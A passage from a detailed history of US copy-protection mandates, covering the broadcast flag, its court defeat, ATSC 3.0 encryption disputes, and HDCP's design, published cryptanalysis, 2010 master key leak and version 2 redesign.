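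Manufacturers would have had 12 months to comply. A company that wilfully broke the rule for profit would have faced a fine of up to $500,000, and individuals up to five years in prison. The Patent and Trademark Office would have set the robustness rules. If VEIL stopped working, the office could have ordered improvements only to VEIL itself.

MPAA representatives told UPI in 2006 that a mandate would end the competitive disadvantage for manufacturers that honoured the flag voluntarily. That argument persuades only manufacturers that already want to honour the flag. Next TV reported that the cable channel HBO also backed the bill. But the head of the electronics makers' association had dismissed the idea of any law on the analogue gap, and EFF called the bill a variant of Hollings's.

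Choosing VEIL also meant that the law would have depended on a secret specification. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked the company that sold VEIL for a copy. He wrote in CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) that the company wanted $10,000 and a promise not to discuss the contents with anyone, and would have given him only the half that covered detecting the mark. Without the specification, outsiders could not estimate how much the mandate would add to the price of a television, or how often it would block lawful copying by mistake. The DVD specifications were secret too, but they bound only companies that chose to sign the licence. The 2005 bill went to a House subcommittee and never came out.

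### What the successful mandates had in common

One explanation of these outcomes is that Congress mandates a device function when the rule covers a narrow class of devices, their makers have already agreed to it, the makers or their customers get something in return, and the technology is settled.

| Measure | Devices covered | Makers' prior consent | Given in return | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
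| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Home digital music recorders | Yes | Immunity for makers and home tapers | Serial copy flag, agreed in 1989 | Law |
| Macrovision rule, 1998 | Analogue videocassette recorders | Yes, according to Macrovision | Limits on use of the signal; no general design duty | Macrovision's signal, already in use | Law |
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Nearly all digital devices and media software | No | Home copying of television | None chosen | No vote |
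| Analogue-output bill, 2005 | Consumer devices that record or digitise analogue video | No | Limits by type of programme | CGMS-A, in use; VEIL, new and secret | No vote |

The 2005 bill failed even though it covered far fewer devices than Hollings's, named its technology, and placed limits on copyright owners similar to those of 1998. It clearly lacked the manufacturers' agreement, which suggests that their consent mattered more than the other conditions. The joint bill of 1996 also suggests this, since the electronics makers supported it but the computer companies' refusal was enough to stop it. Still, four or five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially because manufacturers agree more readily to a narrow rule built on a technology they know, since they can work out what it will cost them.

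"Something in return" explains the least. Hollings offered viewers a right to copy television at home, but this won his bill no visible support from the companies that would have had to comply. In 1992 the benefit went to the manufacturers themselves, who agreed partly to escape litigation, since songwriters had just sued one of them. The studios had no comparable threat against computer makers in 2002.

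The Macrovision rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. It passed as one subsection of a large copyright statute that the studios wanted for other reasons, so Congress never had to decide whether to enact the rule as a separate law.

Even a mandate that passes may not protect much. The music industry got its 1992 law by accepting a definition that left out computers, and within seven years people were copying music mainly on computers. If the negotiators had insisted on including computers, the computer industry would probably have fought the bill, as it later fought the broader ones. For digital television broadcasts, which the Hollings bill would also have covered, the studios turned to the FCC.

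## Asking a regulator for a mandate: the broadcast flag

American television stations began sending digital signals in the late 1990s, and the studios expected viewers to put the programmes on the internet. The DVD method would not work because stations sent their free broadcasts unencrypted, so television makers needed no key and had no licence to sign. Encrypting the broadcasts would have stopped the digital televisions already in people's homes from showing them.

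The studios backed a broadcast flag instead, a short digital code that a station adds to its signal to mark a programme that viewers should not redistribute over the internet. As with earlier copy-control flags, manufacturers had no reason of their own to obey it, so the studios needed a rule that bound all makers of every kind of receiver, including computers with a television tuner.

The Copy Protection Technical Working Group, the forum that had endorsed the DVD system, set up a subgroup to draft the requirements, and the subgroup's co-chairs reported in June 2002. The companies broadly accepted the flag but disagreed about who should decide which technologies were safe enough to handle flagged programmes. The studios wanted a technology to qualify if enough studios or broadcasters signed off on it, according to *Lessons of the FCC Broadcast Flag Process* (2005), a history by the Center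 for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

### The order of November 2003

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, asked for comments in August 2002, five months after Hollings introduced his bill. Judge Edwards (2005) summarised the arguments in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*. Studios and broadcasters said that without protection their most valuable programmes would move to pay television, which could deliver them more securely. Opponents, including Philips, library associations and thousands of individual viewers, replied that technical limits still made mass retransmission over the internet impractical. They also said that the flag would be costly, stifle innovation and protect programmes poorly, because receivers already sold would not respond to it and new ones could still have unprotected analogue outputs.

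The FCC conceded part of this. When it adopted the flag on 4 November 2003, it wrote that the threat of mass redistribution was "not imminent" but "forthcoming", and that it needed to act first. Acting early made some sense, because every receiver sold in the meantime would have added to the installed base.

From 1 July 2005, any new device that could receive digital broadcasts would have to recognise the flag and protect flagged programmes. It could record these programmes or output them digitally only by a method the FCC had approved. Most of these methods encrypted the programme, so the flag would in effect have switched on encryption inside the home.

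The FCC also limited the flag's purpose to preventing "indiscriminate redistribution" over the internet. Viewers would still be able to copy programmes and use them around the home, and could send them over the internet if the technology protected them adequately.

Two of the five commissioners dissented in part. Michael Copps objected that stations could flag news and public-domain works, and that the FCC's criteria for approving technologies ignored privacy. Jonathan Adelstein shared the objection about the public domain. Kathleen Abernathy voted for the order but had doubts about the FCC's power to adopt it, and hoped a court would review it before the deadline.

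### Thirteen technologies

The FCC opened its first round of applications in January 2004. Ten companies submitted thirteen technologies, and on 4 August the commissioners approved all of them in *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004). The technologies covered recordable discs, memory cards, a digital videotape format, computer software, and the connections between devices.

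One of them, Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), already protected films sent over digital cables between home devices. A DTCP receiver that found the flag would encrypt the programme, but viewers could make as many encrypted copies as they liked. One source could serve up to 34 other devices.

Other technologies fitted the order less well, because their designers had built them for films. HDCP's licence prohibited copying altogether, and the digital videotape format normally allowed only one generation of copies. The FCC approved both, though it attached a condition to the tape format, and warned that it would count copy limits heavily against future applicants.

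Approving technologies also drew the FCC into the details of product design and private licences. DTCP's licensor wanted one approval to cover every type of connection, including future ones. Philips argued that a new connection could mean new technical and legal terms. The FCC agreed and required a separate application and round of public comment for each addition. It withheld approval for DTCP over Bluetooth because the licensor had not submitted the Bluetooth specification.

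Commissioner Martin (2004), in *Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*, raised a concern about DTCP's licence. DTCP was the only openly licensed connection technology that also permitted copying, so most manufacturers would probably need it. The licence required them to promise not to assert any of their own patents that DTCP used. The DVD licence required a similar promise, but a company could stay out of the DVD business. Under the flag rule, a company that refused such terms would have to leave much of the market for digital television equipment.

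### The studios ask for more

Four of the thirteen technologies originally let people watch their recordings elsewhere over the internet. A parent could record a local school's game and send it to a child at college, for example, or someone could watch last night's programme at the office. All four encrypted the programme and limited who could receive it:

- TiVo, which made digital video recorders, allowed transfers to as many as ten recorders or computers on the same customer account.
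- SmartRight, from the electronics company Thomson and its partners, restricted viewing to a limited set of devices that the owner had registered as a private network.
- Microsoft's Windows Media system allowed streaming to a limited number of devices, but no copying.
- RealNetworks limited the number of copies and simultaneous streams in its Helix system.

In March 2003 Fritz Attaway, the MPAA's general counsel, told Congress that the flag was not meant to prevent secure delivery "to your summer home or to your office". But by February 2004 the MPAA wanted to confine programmes to devices in or very near the home, and gave the yard, garage and driveway as examples. It later told the FCC that it did not oppose remote viewing in principle, but that remote viewing needed more study before anyone allowed it.

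The change was meant to protect regional limits on viewing and had little to do with mass copying. Studios sell programmes market by market, and a viewer who streams a programme from another city gets round that division. The National Football League and Major League Baseball also objected, because they sometimes keep a game off local television to help sell tickets and feared that fans would stream it from a city where it was on air. CDT saw this as an attempt to turn a rule against mass redistribution into general control over viewing outside the home. Region control had entered the DVD licence in much the same way, but the DVD negotiators had never promised the public a narrower purpose.

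All four companies first told the FCC that limits on distance were outside the scope of the proceeding. On 19 May 2004 the MPAA sent applicants a memo with the technical limits it would accept. Programmes could pass through no more than three network hops, and a receiving device had to answer a test message within 7 milliseconds. Thomson, RealNetworks and Microsoft accepted both limits, and the MPAA dropped its opposition to their applications. RealNetworks and Thomson copied whole passages of the memo into their letters to the FCC. DTCP's licensor adopted the same limits for home networks.

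TiVo refused to add distance limits, and the FCC approved its system anyway. The commissioners wrote that their goal had never been to prevent all "unauthorized" redistribution, and that the worries about local television markets were "speculative and irrelevant" to that goal. They considered TiVo's ten-device limit and its checks on each device enough. For similar reasons, they approved SmartRight without the distance limits, although Thomson had already agreed to them. Commissioner Martin would have required TiVo to add the limits for the time being. The MPAA asked the FCC to reconsider.

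The FCC therefore kept to its original purpose, but the studios had still changed the designs of products they didn't make. CDT blamed the process, in which the FCC could consider any factor it thought relevant, had set no deadline for decisions, and had left it unclear who had to prove what. Applicants could avoid opposition by giving in to the studios, whereas fighting them risked reaching the market months after competitors. The matching text in the letters is strong evidence of the studios' influence. It is less clear that Microsoft and RealNetworks could have won approval by refusing the studios' demands, because the FCC found that their systems lacked the ties between a customer's devices that TiVo and SmartRight had.

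CDT also considered the studios' original plan, under which either industry or the FCC could have approved a technology. The MPAA's coalition did not oppose nine of the technologies, so those would probably have been approved almost at once. Once the other three companies gave in, TiVo would have been the only company still waiting for FCC approval, while its competitors were already cleared to sell.

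### What three hops and 7 milliseconds can show

CDT mistakenly gave the hop limit as "3 milliseconds" because the setting is called "time to live". As the FCC explained, the limit is the number of routers (devices that pass data from one network to another) that a packet of data can pass through before one of them discards it. Each router subtracts one from the count.

A limit of three hops is a poor measure of distance. Three routers could all be in one house, or a single long cable could join two of them on different continents. The limit is also easy to evade with a virtual private network, which wraps each packet inside another one, so the routers along the way reduce only the outer packet's count. TiVo's lawyer pointed this out to the FCC, the MPAA's lawyer agreed that it was obvious, and the FCC concluded that the hop limit was inadequate without some other control.

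The 7-millisecond limit is harder to evade because it depends on the speed of light. One device sends a message, the other replies, and the first measures how long the exchange took. The signal covers the distance twice, so

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so it covers 1,400 km in 0.007 seconds. Because the signal has to go out and back, a device that replies within that time can be no more than 700 km away by fibre. A radio signal travels through the air at close to 300,000 km per second, which raises the maximum to about 1,050 km. Anyone who can't rule out a radio link has to use the larger figure. The same arithmetic applies to the timing checks researchers have since proposed for AI chips.

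A reply within 7 milliseconds can therefore rule out a device on another continent, since no equipment can make a signal travel faster than light, but it cannot show that the device is in the same house. A circle with a radius of 700 km covers about 1.5 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of Texas. New York and Boston are only about 300 km apart, and each has its own television stations and football teams. On a perfectly direct fibre, a signal could travel between them and back in 3 milliseconds, leaving 4 milliseconds for routers and processing. Real cables are less direct and real equipment is slower, so many such connections would have failed the test, but the limit could not guarantee that a game stayed in its local market.

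A device in the next room can reply slowly if the wireless network is busy, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a device is far away. Each millisecond not spent on travel shortens the range in fibre by 100 km. A device that needs 5 milliseconds to prepare its answer can pass only if it is within 200 km. The MPAA's memo allowed for such delays by letting devices repeat the test and count only the fastest reply, which is sound because delays can only make a device look farther away than it is.

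The test also depends on the device keeping its key secret. The memo required a cryptographic exchange so that only the device asking for the programme could answer. But someone who extracted the key could put it in a computer near the source, let that computer answer, and forward the programme anywhere. After a successful test, the two devices could also go 24 hours without another measurement if the source stayed on and they were never out of contact for more than two hours. That is long enough to take a laptop to another city. The hop limit would still have applied there, but it had the weakness that TiVo's lawyer had described.

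### American Library Association v. FCC

While the FCC was approving technologies, nine library and consumer groups, led by the American Library Association, went to the federal appeals court in Washington to challenge the agency's power to issue the order.

The groups first had to show that the rule would probably harm at least one of their members, a requirement known as standing. After hearing the case in February 2005, the judges asked for more evidence on this point, and the groups sent 13 affidavits. The decisive one came from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University. Her library was helping a professor put short clips from a Univision talk show on a password-protected website for a distance-learning Spanish course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, and the flag would probably have stopped it.

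The MPAA, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, contested standing, although the FCC did not. The MPAA argued that any harm would be the fault of manufacturers, who might one day get approval for devices that allowed such uses. Edwards called this argument "specious", because the rule would probably stop the library from sharing clips that it could otherwise share.

The main question was whether Congress had given the FCC the power to make the rule. No statute told the FCC to control what viewers did with programmes they had received. The FCC relied on its ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules that support its express duties. It can use this power only if a rule meets two conditions:

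1. The subject of the rule falls within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire or radio.
2. The rule is reasonably ancillary to the FCC's performance of a duty that Congress has assigned to it.

The FCC argued that the flag met both conditions. It said televisions fell under the statute's definition of radio communication, which includes "apparatus" for receiving signals. It also said the rule would support the move to digital television, which Congress had told the FCC to promote.

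The court ruled on 6 May 2005 that the flag failed the first condition. The definition covers apparatus only when it is incidental to a transmission. The FCC may regulate the broadcast, but the flag takes effect only after the broadcast has arrived, for example when a television blocks a programme from being sent to the internet. Edwards compared the case with an earlier one about the Sears Tower in Chicago, whose construction threatened to cause ghost images on nearby televisions. The FCC had no power over the tower, even though it would affect reception, because putting up a building is not communication.

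Earlier legislation also suggested that the FCC lacked general authority over receivers. In 1962 Congress let the FCC require televisions to receive all channels, but only after removing a broader power to set performance standards from the bill. In 1982 Congress authorised the FCC to set standards to protect home electronics from radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC had always had general authority over receivers. The FCC also admitted that it had never used its ancillary power in this way in more than 70 years.

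The ruling came eight weeks before the manufacturers' deadline. The court did not need to decide the groups' other two claims, that the rule conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had not justified it properly. It also did not hold that Congress lacked the power to mandate a flag.

### Back to Congress, and a second defeat in court

Supporters of the flag asked Congress for the missing authority almost immediately. CDT did not endorse the idea, but it proposed safeguards in case Congress went ahead. Under its proposal, the FCC would judge a technology mainly by whether it stopped ordinary users from redistributing programmes indiscriminately. Objectors would have to prove their case, and the FCC would have to decide by a fixed deadline.

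The most promising attempt came in 2006, when Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the Commerce Committee, included the flag in a large telecommunications bill. The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. The main fight was over whether internet providers had to treat all traffic equally, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how much support the flag had. The FCC removed the flag from its rulebook in 2011.

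The FCC then lost its encoding rules, which had protected viewers by limiting the restrictions that television companies could place on their programmes. The rules guaranteed, for example, that viewers could record programmes. The FCC had adopted them for cable and satellite companies in 2003, based on an agreement between the cable industry and electronics makers. EchoStar, a satellite company that was not part of the agreement, sued. In *EchoStar Satellite LLC v. FCC* (2013), the appeals court in Washington held that the FCC had no authority to impose the rules on satellite companies. The court struck down the whole order, including the rules for cable.

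The two decisions left the FCC unable to make manufacturers obey a flag, and left in doubt whether it could stop television companies from imposing their own restrictions.

### Encrypting the new broadcasts

American stations are moving to a newer broadcast standard called ATSC 3.0, or NextGen TV. The FCC permitted it in 2017, and by October 2025 stations were using it in more than 90 markets, which together have over 70% of the population, according to the FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025). Most existing televisions cannot receive it, so viewers need new equipment anyway. Broadcasters can therefore encrypt the new signals without cutting off older televisions, and many have.

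This lets broadcasters use the DVD method of giving keys only to manufacturers that accept the terms of a private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA). The big networks and several large station owners founded the A3SA. Its system uses Widevine, the Google technology that also protects many streaming services. No law requires anyone to encrypt broadcasts or accept the terms, so the system avoids the legal weakness that defeated the flag in court.

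A3SA says that encryption protects programmes from piracy and provides for "future monetization opportunities". The station owner Gray told FCC staff in March 2026 that professional sports leagues also demand such protection wherever it is technically feasible, according to TV Tech's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe*.

For now, encryption can do little against piracy. With few exceptions, the FCC requires stations that adopt the new standard to keep broadcasting their main channel in the old one, which is unencrypted. Anyone can copy a programme by recording the old signal, though the picture may be poorer. In October 2025 the FCC proposed ending this requirement, which would let stations stop broadcasting the unencrypted signal.

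Some viewers have already lost channels because of the licence. SiliconDust, a small American company, sells the HDHomeRun, which receives broadcasts and passes them to other screens over a home network. In October 2020 it became the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market. When stations began encrypting, owners lost channels they had bought the box to watch, because SiliconDust had not obtained approval to decrypt them. Pearl TV, a group of station owners that helped to found A3SA, pointed out that the box lacked a Widevine licence and contained a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, the Chinese company that the FCC treats as a security threat. SiliconDust replied that A3SA's side had invented these requirements seven months after certifying a number of its player devices. The security concern may be genuine, but either way, viewers bought equipment that met the published broadcast standard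 and could not use it to watch the encrypted channels.

Public Knowledge (2025) and other consumer groups objected that A3SA's terms are confidential and that some licences last only 10 or 30 years, after which a working television might lose access to encrypted channels. A3SA replied that it applies the same policies to all makers of a given type of device.

A3SA has also adopted its own encoding rules, which let viewers make unlimited copies of encrypted broadcasts, keep them indefinitely and skip the advertisements. These permissions apply only while the station also broadcasts the programme unencrypted in the old standard. If stations stopped doing that, viewers would lose the permissions and the unencrypted alternative at the same time. The FCC has asked whether it should make the rules binding on all encrypted broadcasts. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations'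 trade association, said it would not object. But the FCC also asked whether it has the authority to do so, and cited the EchoStar decision.

The licence may come to govern stations as well as manufacturers. A3SA runs a separate system in which stations digitally sign their signals to prove where they come from. Weigel, a broadcaster, told the FCC that A3SA plans to set a date, called "high noon", after which certified televisions will no longer show unsigned broadcasts. Weigel simulated the change with a test laboratory and found that even unencrypted channels would disappear if they lacked an A3SA certificate. A station that broke A3SA's terms could then lose its audience even though it still held a government licence to broadcast.

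### A mandate for the tuner

The broadcasters also want a mandate, though a narrower one than the flag. In February 2025 the NAB asked the FCC to require ATSC 3.0 tuners in all new televisions and to end the old broadcasts in February 2028 in the 55 largest markets and in February 2030 elsewhere. For the tuner requirement, it relied on the 1962 law, which expressly allows the FCC to ensure that televisions can receive every channel. This rule would govern the reception of broadcasts, so it avoids the problem that defeated the flag.

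A tuner requirement combined with encryption, though, could achieve much of what the flag was meant to do. The law would require manufacturers to include the tuner, and they would then need A3SA's licence for it to be of much use. Public Knowledge argued that the FCC would be giving a private body control over whether a television works, and that this would exceed the FCC's authority under the 2005 decision. That argument might not succeed, because the tuner rule itself would not regulate copying. The FCC also asked for comments on whether to require manufacturers to ensure that their televisions can display encrypted channels.

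Consumer groups also argue that A3SA's system fails the legal definition of broadcasting, which is transmission meant for the public. In 1987 the FCC listed signs that a service is not broadcasting, including a private contract between the viewer and the provider, and encryption that makes the service unusable without a decoder. When the FCC authorised ATSC 3.0, it accepted that stations might encrypt free channels, but said that viewers must not need special equipment that the broadcaster supplied and programmed. The NAB says that encrypted signals fully satisfy the definition. Viewers do buy their televisions in ordinary shops and sign no contract with the station.

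On 28 October 2025, the FCC requested comment on all these questions. Public Knowledge (2026) and the broadcasters filed their answers in January. In March, Lon.TV, a blog that opposes the encryption, reported in *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026) that the issue was awaiting a decision. To support their case, broadcasters had sent the FCC a government report on piracy, but the blog said the report didn't show anyone stealing over-the-air signals. A letter published by Rep. Wied's office (2026) the same month urged the FCC to complete the move to the new standard.

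A3SA said at the broadcasters' convention in April that the "vast majority" of NextGen TV devices could decrypt the signals, according to TV Tech's *A3SA* (2026), which put total sales at 18.5 million. That suggests most buyers have not had the HDHomeRun owners' problem, but it does not settle the complaint about competition, because the devices that work are the ones whose makers accepted the licence. The timetable was still under debate in September, when an analysis covered in *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) compared setting no required date with setting an earlier or a later target.

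In the autumn the dispute turned to a nationwide test of the emergency alert system. SiliconDust asked the FCC to have stations switch off encryption for the test, so that every ATSC 3.0 receiver could show the alert. It was still pressing the request in late October (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). According to Lon.TV, the NAB and an emergency-alerting group wanted encryption left on and said few receivers would be affected. On 24 November, SiliconDust told Radio & Television Business Report that three services had switched it off and most had not (*Silicondust*, 2026). The FCC appears not to have ruled on encryption by then, more than a year after it asked for comments.

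## Protecting the cable to the screen: HDCP

Around 2000, manufacturers began to replace the analogue cable between the player and the screen with a digital one. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the video on that cable. Before sending any video, the player also checks that the screen holds keys from the licensing body.

Intel designed HDCP for DVI, a digital connection for computer monitors, with help from the chip company Silicon Image. Intel showed drafts to the Copy Protection Technical Working Group and published version 1.0 on 17 February 2000 as *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Digital Content Protection LLC, 2000). Intel owns Digital Content Protection, which licenses HDCP. HDMI, the usual connector on televisions today, later used the same protection.

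HDCP protects video that the player has already decompressed. In that form, a two-hour high-definition film takes up more than a terabyte (1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 24 times a second for 7,200 seconds). No home computer of 2000 could have stored it. Someone copying films had easier places to attack, and the designers may have thought an inexpensive system was enough.

### Licences that require other licences

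HDCP spread because the licences for films obliged makers to use it on their products' digital outputs, though no statute required it. *Content Protection Technology for Consumer Electronics* (Dixon, 2009) explained that a company that took the DVD licence had to put HDCP on any DVI or HDMI output. The licence for AACS, the system that encrypts Blu-ray discs, approved HDCP as one of three ways to protect a digital output. Contracts for television and online services had similar terms. Sample wording in Law Insider's *Digital Outputs* forbids a service from letting decrypted content leave a device digitally unless HDCP or a similar system protects it.

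Websites can apply the rule too. The *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, lists the HDCP versions that a site can check for through the browser. A streaming service can then withhold its highest-resolution video from a computer whose connection to the screen doesn't support the required version.

This put pressure on companies that had never dealt with the studios. A television maker needs no film keys, so the DVD licence cannot bind it. But its customers' players will not send protected video to a screen without HDCP, so it signs an HDCP licence. Under Digital Content Protection's terms, a screen may hold the video only for as long as it takes to display it, and may not pass it on in analogue form. A box that relays the video must encrypt it again. A maker that seriously breaks these rules owes its profits on the products, with a minimum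 of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million.

The licences also depend on each other for enforcement. The HDCP licence does not require a player to do anything when a screen's keys appear on the revocation list, but it warns makers that the licence for the disc or broadcast system may require the player to act.

### DTCP and the right to record

Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba created DTCP to protect video on FireWire and USB cables, and later extended it to home networks. These connections usually carry compressed video, which is small enough to record, so DTCP needed rules about recording. The FCC approved DTCP for flagged broadcasts.

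HDCP has no equivalent of DTCP's four copy settings. A television doesn't need to store a film to show it, so Intel could simply ban copying.

The difference probably also reflects who designed the two systems. Four of the five DTCP companies sold home electronics, and their customers expected to record television. A chip company designed HDCP with monitors in mind. HDCP ended up in far more living rooms because HDMI, rather than FireWire, became the standard way to connect a television.

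### How two devices agree on a key

Each version 1 device contains 40 secret numbers, each 56 bits long (about 17 decimal digits). It also has a public identifier, a string of 40 binary digits of which exactly 20 are ones. When someone connects a player to a television, the two devices go through these steps:

1. The player sends its identifier and a random number.
2. The television replies with its own identifier. The player checks that this has 20 ones and is not on the revocation list.
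3. Each device uses the other's identifier to select from its own secret numbers. Wherever the other's identifier has a one, it takes the secret number in that position. It adds up the 20 numbers and keeps the last 56 bits of the total.
4. Both devices now have the same total, which has never crossed the cable. They combine it with the random number to produce an encryption key and a short check value.
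5. The television has 100 milliseconds to make its check value available. If this matches the player's value, the player starts sending encrypted video.

The devices change the encryption key for every frame, and the player repeats the check about every two seconds. If a box such as an amplifier sits between the player and the screen, it reports the identifiers of everything attached to it, so the player can look for revoked devices among them. Because each identifier is permanent and public, someone could also use it to track people, which the licence forbids.

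The totals match because the licensing body calculates every device's secret numbers from one secret table, 40 rows by 40 columns. That table is the master key. A version with two rows and two columns shows how it works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

A device's identifier selects rows of the table, and the device's secret numbers are the sum of those rows. Device A has the identifier (1,0), which selects the first row, so its secret numbers are (3,1). Device B has the identifier (0,1), which selects the second row, so its secret numbers are (1,2).

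When they connect, A uses B's identifier, (0,1), to pick the second of its own numbers, which is 1. B uses A's identifier, (1,0), to pick its first number, also 1. The two numbers match because the table is symmetric, meaning the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the entry in row 2, column 1. Somebody listening on the cable learns only the two identifiers, and cannot work out the shared number from them without the secrets of at least one device.

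In the real system, one identifier selects 20 rows of the table and the other selects 20 columns. The shared total is the sum of the 400 entries where those rows and columns cross.

Suppose somebody opens both toy devices and reads out their secrets, (3,1) and (1,2), which are the two rows of the master table. With these rows, the attacker can make a device that the licensing body never issued. If the new device has the identifier (1,1), ignoring for this small example the rule that half the digits must be ones, its secret numbers are the sum of the two rows, (4,3).

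If the forged device connects to A, A adds both its numbers and gets 3 + 1 = 4. The forged device selects its first number, which is also 4. If it connects to B, B gets 1 + 2 = 3, and the forged device selects its second number, which is also 3. Because the results match each time, neither A nor B can distinguish the forged device from a licensed product.

### Forty devices are enough

The year after HDCP was published, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the same attack works on the full table. With the secrets of 40 suitable devices, a desktop computer could recover the master key in a few seconds. Because HDCP uses only addition, each opened device gives the attacker simple linear equations about the table, and 40 devices give enough of them to solve for every entry.

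The 40 identifiers have to produce equations none of which can be derived from the others. In a simulation, a random set of 40 met this condition about 30% of the time. The chance of finding a suitable set rose to 94% with 44 devices to choose from, and to 99.9% with 50. Devices also give out their identifiers freely, so an attacker could check a set before opening any of the devices.

Crosby and colleagues suggested that an attacker could get the secrets by reverse-engineering 40 programs that used HDCP, taking apart 40 devices, or buying keys from the licensing body, which then charged $16,000 for 10,000 sets. In effect, they wrote, "the trusted authority sells a large portion of its master secret" to every licensee. A company that misused its keys would risk heavy damages, but one employee with access to them could work out the master secret and publish it, and nothing in it would show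 whose keys it came from.

Digitally signing the identifiers would not have fixed the design. It would have stopped an attacker from inventing new identifiers, but anyone with the table could still have decrypted the video on a cable or copied the signed identity of a real television. The paper recommended abandoning HDCP for standard cryptography.

Intel wanted a design with fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip, which is apparently why it invented its own method. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure version with a standard public-key circuit would need just under 30,000. Ed Felten pointed out in CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that advanced processors in 2001 had tens of millions of gates. The comparison is a little unfair, since a cheap monitor has no such processor, but even in a monitor, 20,000 more gates seems a small addition for a system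 meant to last for decades.

The paper did not stop HDCP's development or use. Digital Content Protection issued versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 between 2003 and 2006, and manufacturers kept building products that used the same table. In 2006 Felten saw no effect on Hollywood's plans and thought somebody was "virtually certain" to publish the master key within a few years. One reader replied that the encryption's strength hardly mattered, because the anti-circumvention statute would protect even weak encryption, and manufacturers would still have to ask for keys on the licensor's terms.

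### The master key appears

On 13 September 2010, someone posted an array of numbers online and described it as HDCP's master key, according to Felten's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, published by CITP. Three days later Intel confirmed that the key was genuine, Silicon UK reported. Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop said the company was investigating how anyone had obtained or worked out the numbers. Either the 2001 attack or a theft from the licensing body would explain the leak.

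HDCP's remedy for leaks was to put the identifier of a compromised device on the revocation list. That is useless against a person who has the master key, for several reasons:

- There are about 138 billion identifiers with 20 ones and 20 zeros. When the licensing body blocks one, the attacker can pick another and calculate its secret numbers.
- The attacker can choose an identifier that belongs to somebody's real television. Blocking it would black out an innocent owner's screen.
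- A forged screen can copy back whatever identifier the player has just sent and calculate the matching secrets on the spot. Version 1 players do not check whether the other device has the same identifier as they do. Crosby and colleagues had described this trick in 2001.

Revocation is slow even for ordinary leaks. The current licence lets the licensing body revoke an identifier if somebody has copied or leaked its keys, or if a court, the US National Security Agency or another authority requires it. The maker normally gets 15 business days' notice and can take the dispute to arbitration. If a court allows an urgent revocation that the arbitrator later rejects, the licensing body can either reverse it or pay up to $25 per device. These procedures protect makers and their customers from mistakes, but they work only if an attacker cannot produce a new identifier in seconds.

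The licensing body could not replace the master key with a new table either. New players would then have failed with every existing television, and the licence forbids changes that stop older products from working with newer ones.

The leak still did less damage than the break of the DVD system. One reason, according to a report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), was that a program could unscramble a DVD, whereas capturing HDCP video took special hardware. Several of Schneier's readers, including one who used such equipment in particle physics, replied that a programmable chip would be enough. One reader put the price of a suitable computer card at $300 to $500.

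A better explanation is that pirates did not need the cable because they could already copy the compressed film from a Blu-ray disc. That was faster than recording a terabyte of raw video and compressing it again. We can therefore learn little from the leak about how well HDCP would have held up if the disc had been secure.

### What version 2 changed

The licensing body, Digital Content Protection LLC, already had a replacement when the leak happened. Its *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2008) had set out version 2.0 almost two years earlier. Version 2.2 followed in August 2012.

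Version 2 drops the shared table. Each screen has its own pair of keys, one secret and one public, for RSA, a standard public-key method. The licensing body signs a certificate that ties the public key to that screen's identifier. The player checks the signature, generates a random 128-bit key and encrypts it with the screen's public key. Only a device with the matching secret key can recover the random key, which the player and screen then use to set up the encryption of the video. Version 2 encrypts the video with the standard AES cipher instead of Intel's own.

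An attacker who opens 40 screens now gets only the identities of those 40. Inventing a new one would require the licensing body's signing key, which no product contains. Revocation can therefore work again, because a blocked attacker has to break into another real device. To help trace leaks, the licence requires companies that sell chips with keys inside to record who received which identifiers and to keep those records for three years.

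Makers still share one secret, a constant that the licensing body gives to each of them. To imitate a screen, someone with a leaked copy would also need a secret RSA key and its signed certificate.

The player also times the screen's reply, to make it harder to relay video to a distant device. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012) allows 7 milliseconds. The MPAA had proposed the same limit for flagged broadcasts, and it has the same weakness here when used to measure distance.

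Old televisions still needed the broken version of HDCP after better cryptography became available. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer, told Cablefax in 2010 that set-top boxes would have to support that version for as long as people used those sets. An attacker could then pretend to be an old television and get the weaker protection. Version 2.2 partly deals with this by letting a studio or service mark video that no device may pass on to a version 1 screen. The mark is practical only for video that owners of old screens do not expect to receive in full quality, which has meant 4K.

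### Why makers still use a broken system

Intel's spokesman said after the leak that HDCP would "remain effective" and cited the large number of licensed devices, according to TechPowerUp. The prediction was largely right. In July 2026 the licensing body still offered licences and keys for version 1, almost 16 years after the leak let anyone calculate those keys for free.

Part of the reason is that compliance costs little. A licensee pays $15,000 a year, and a million sets of device keys cost another $15,000, or 1.5 cents a set. The circuits are available as ready-made designs. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection*, documentation for its programmable chips, describes designs for both version 1.4 and version 2.3.

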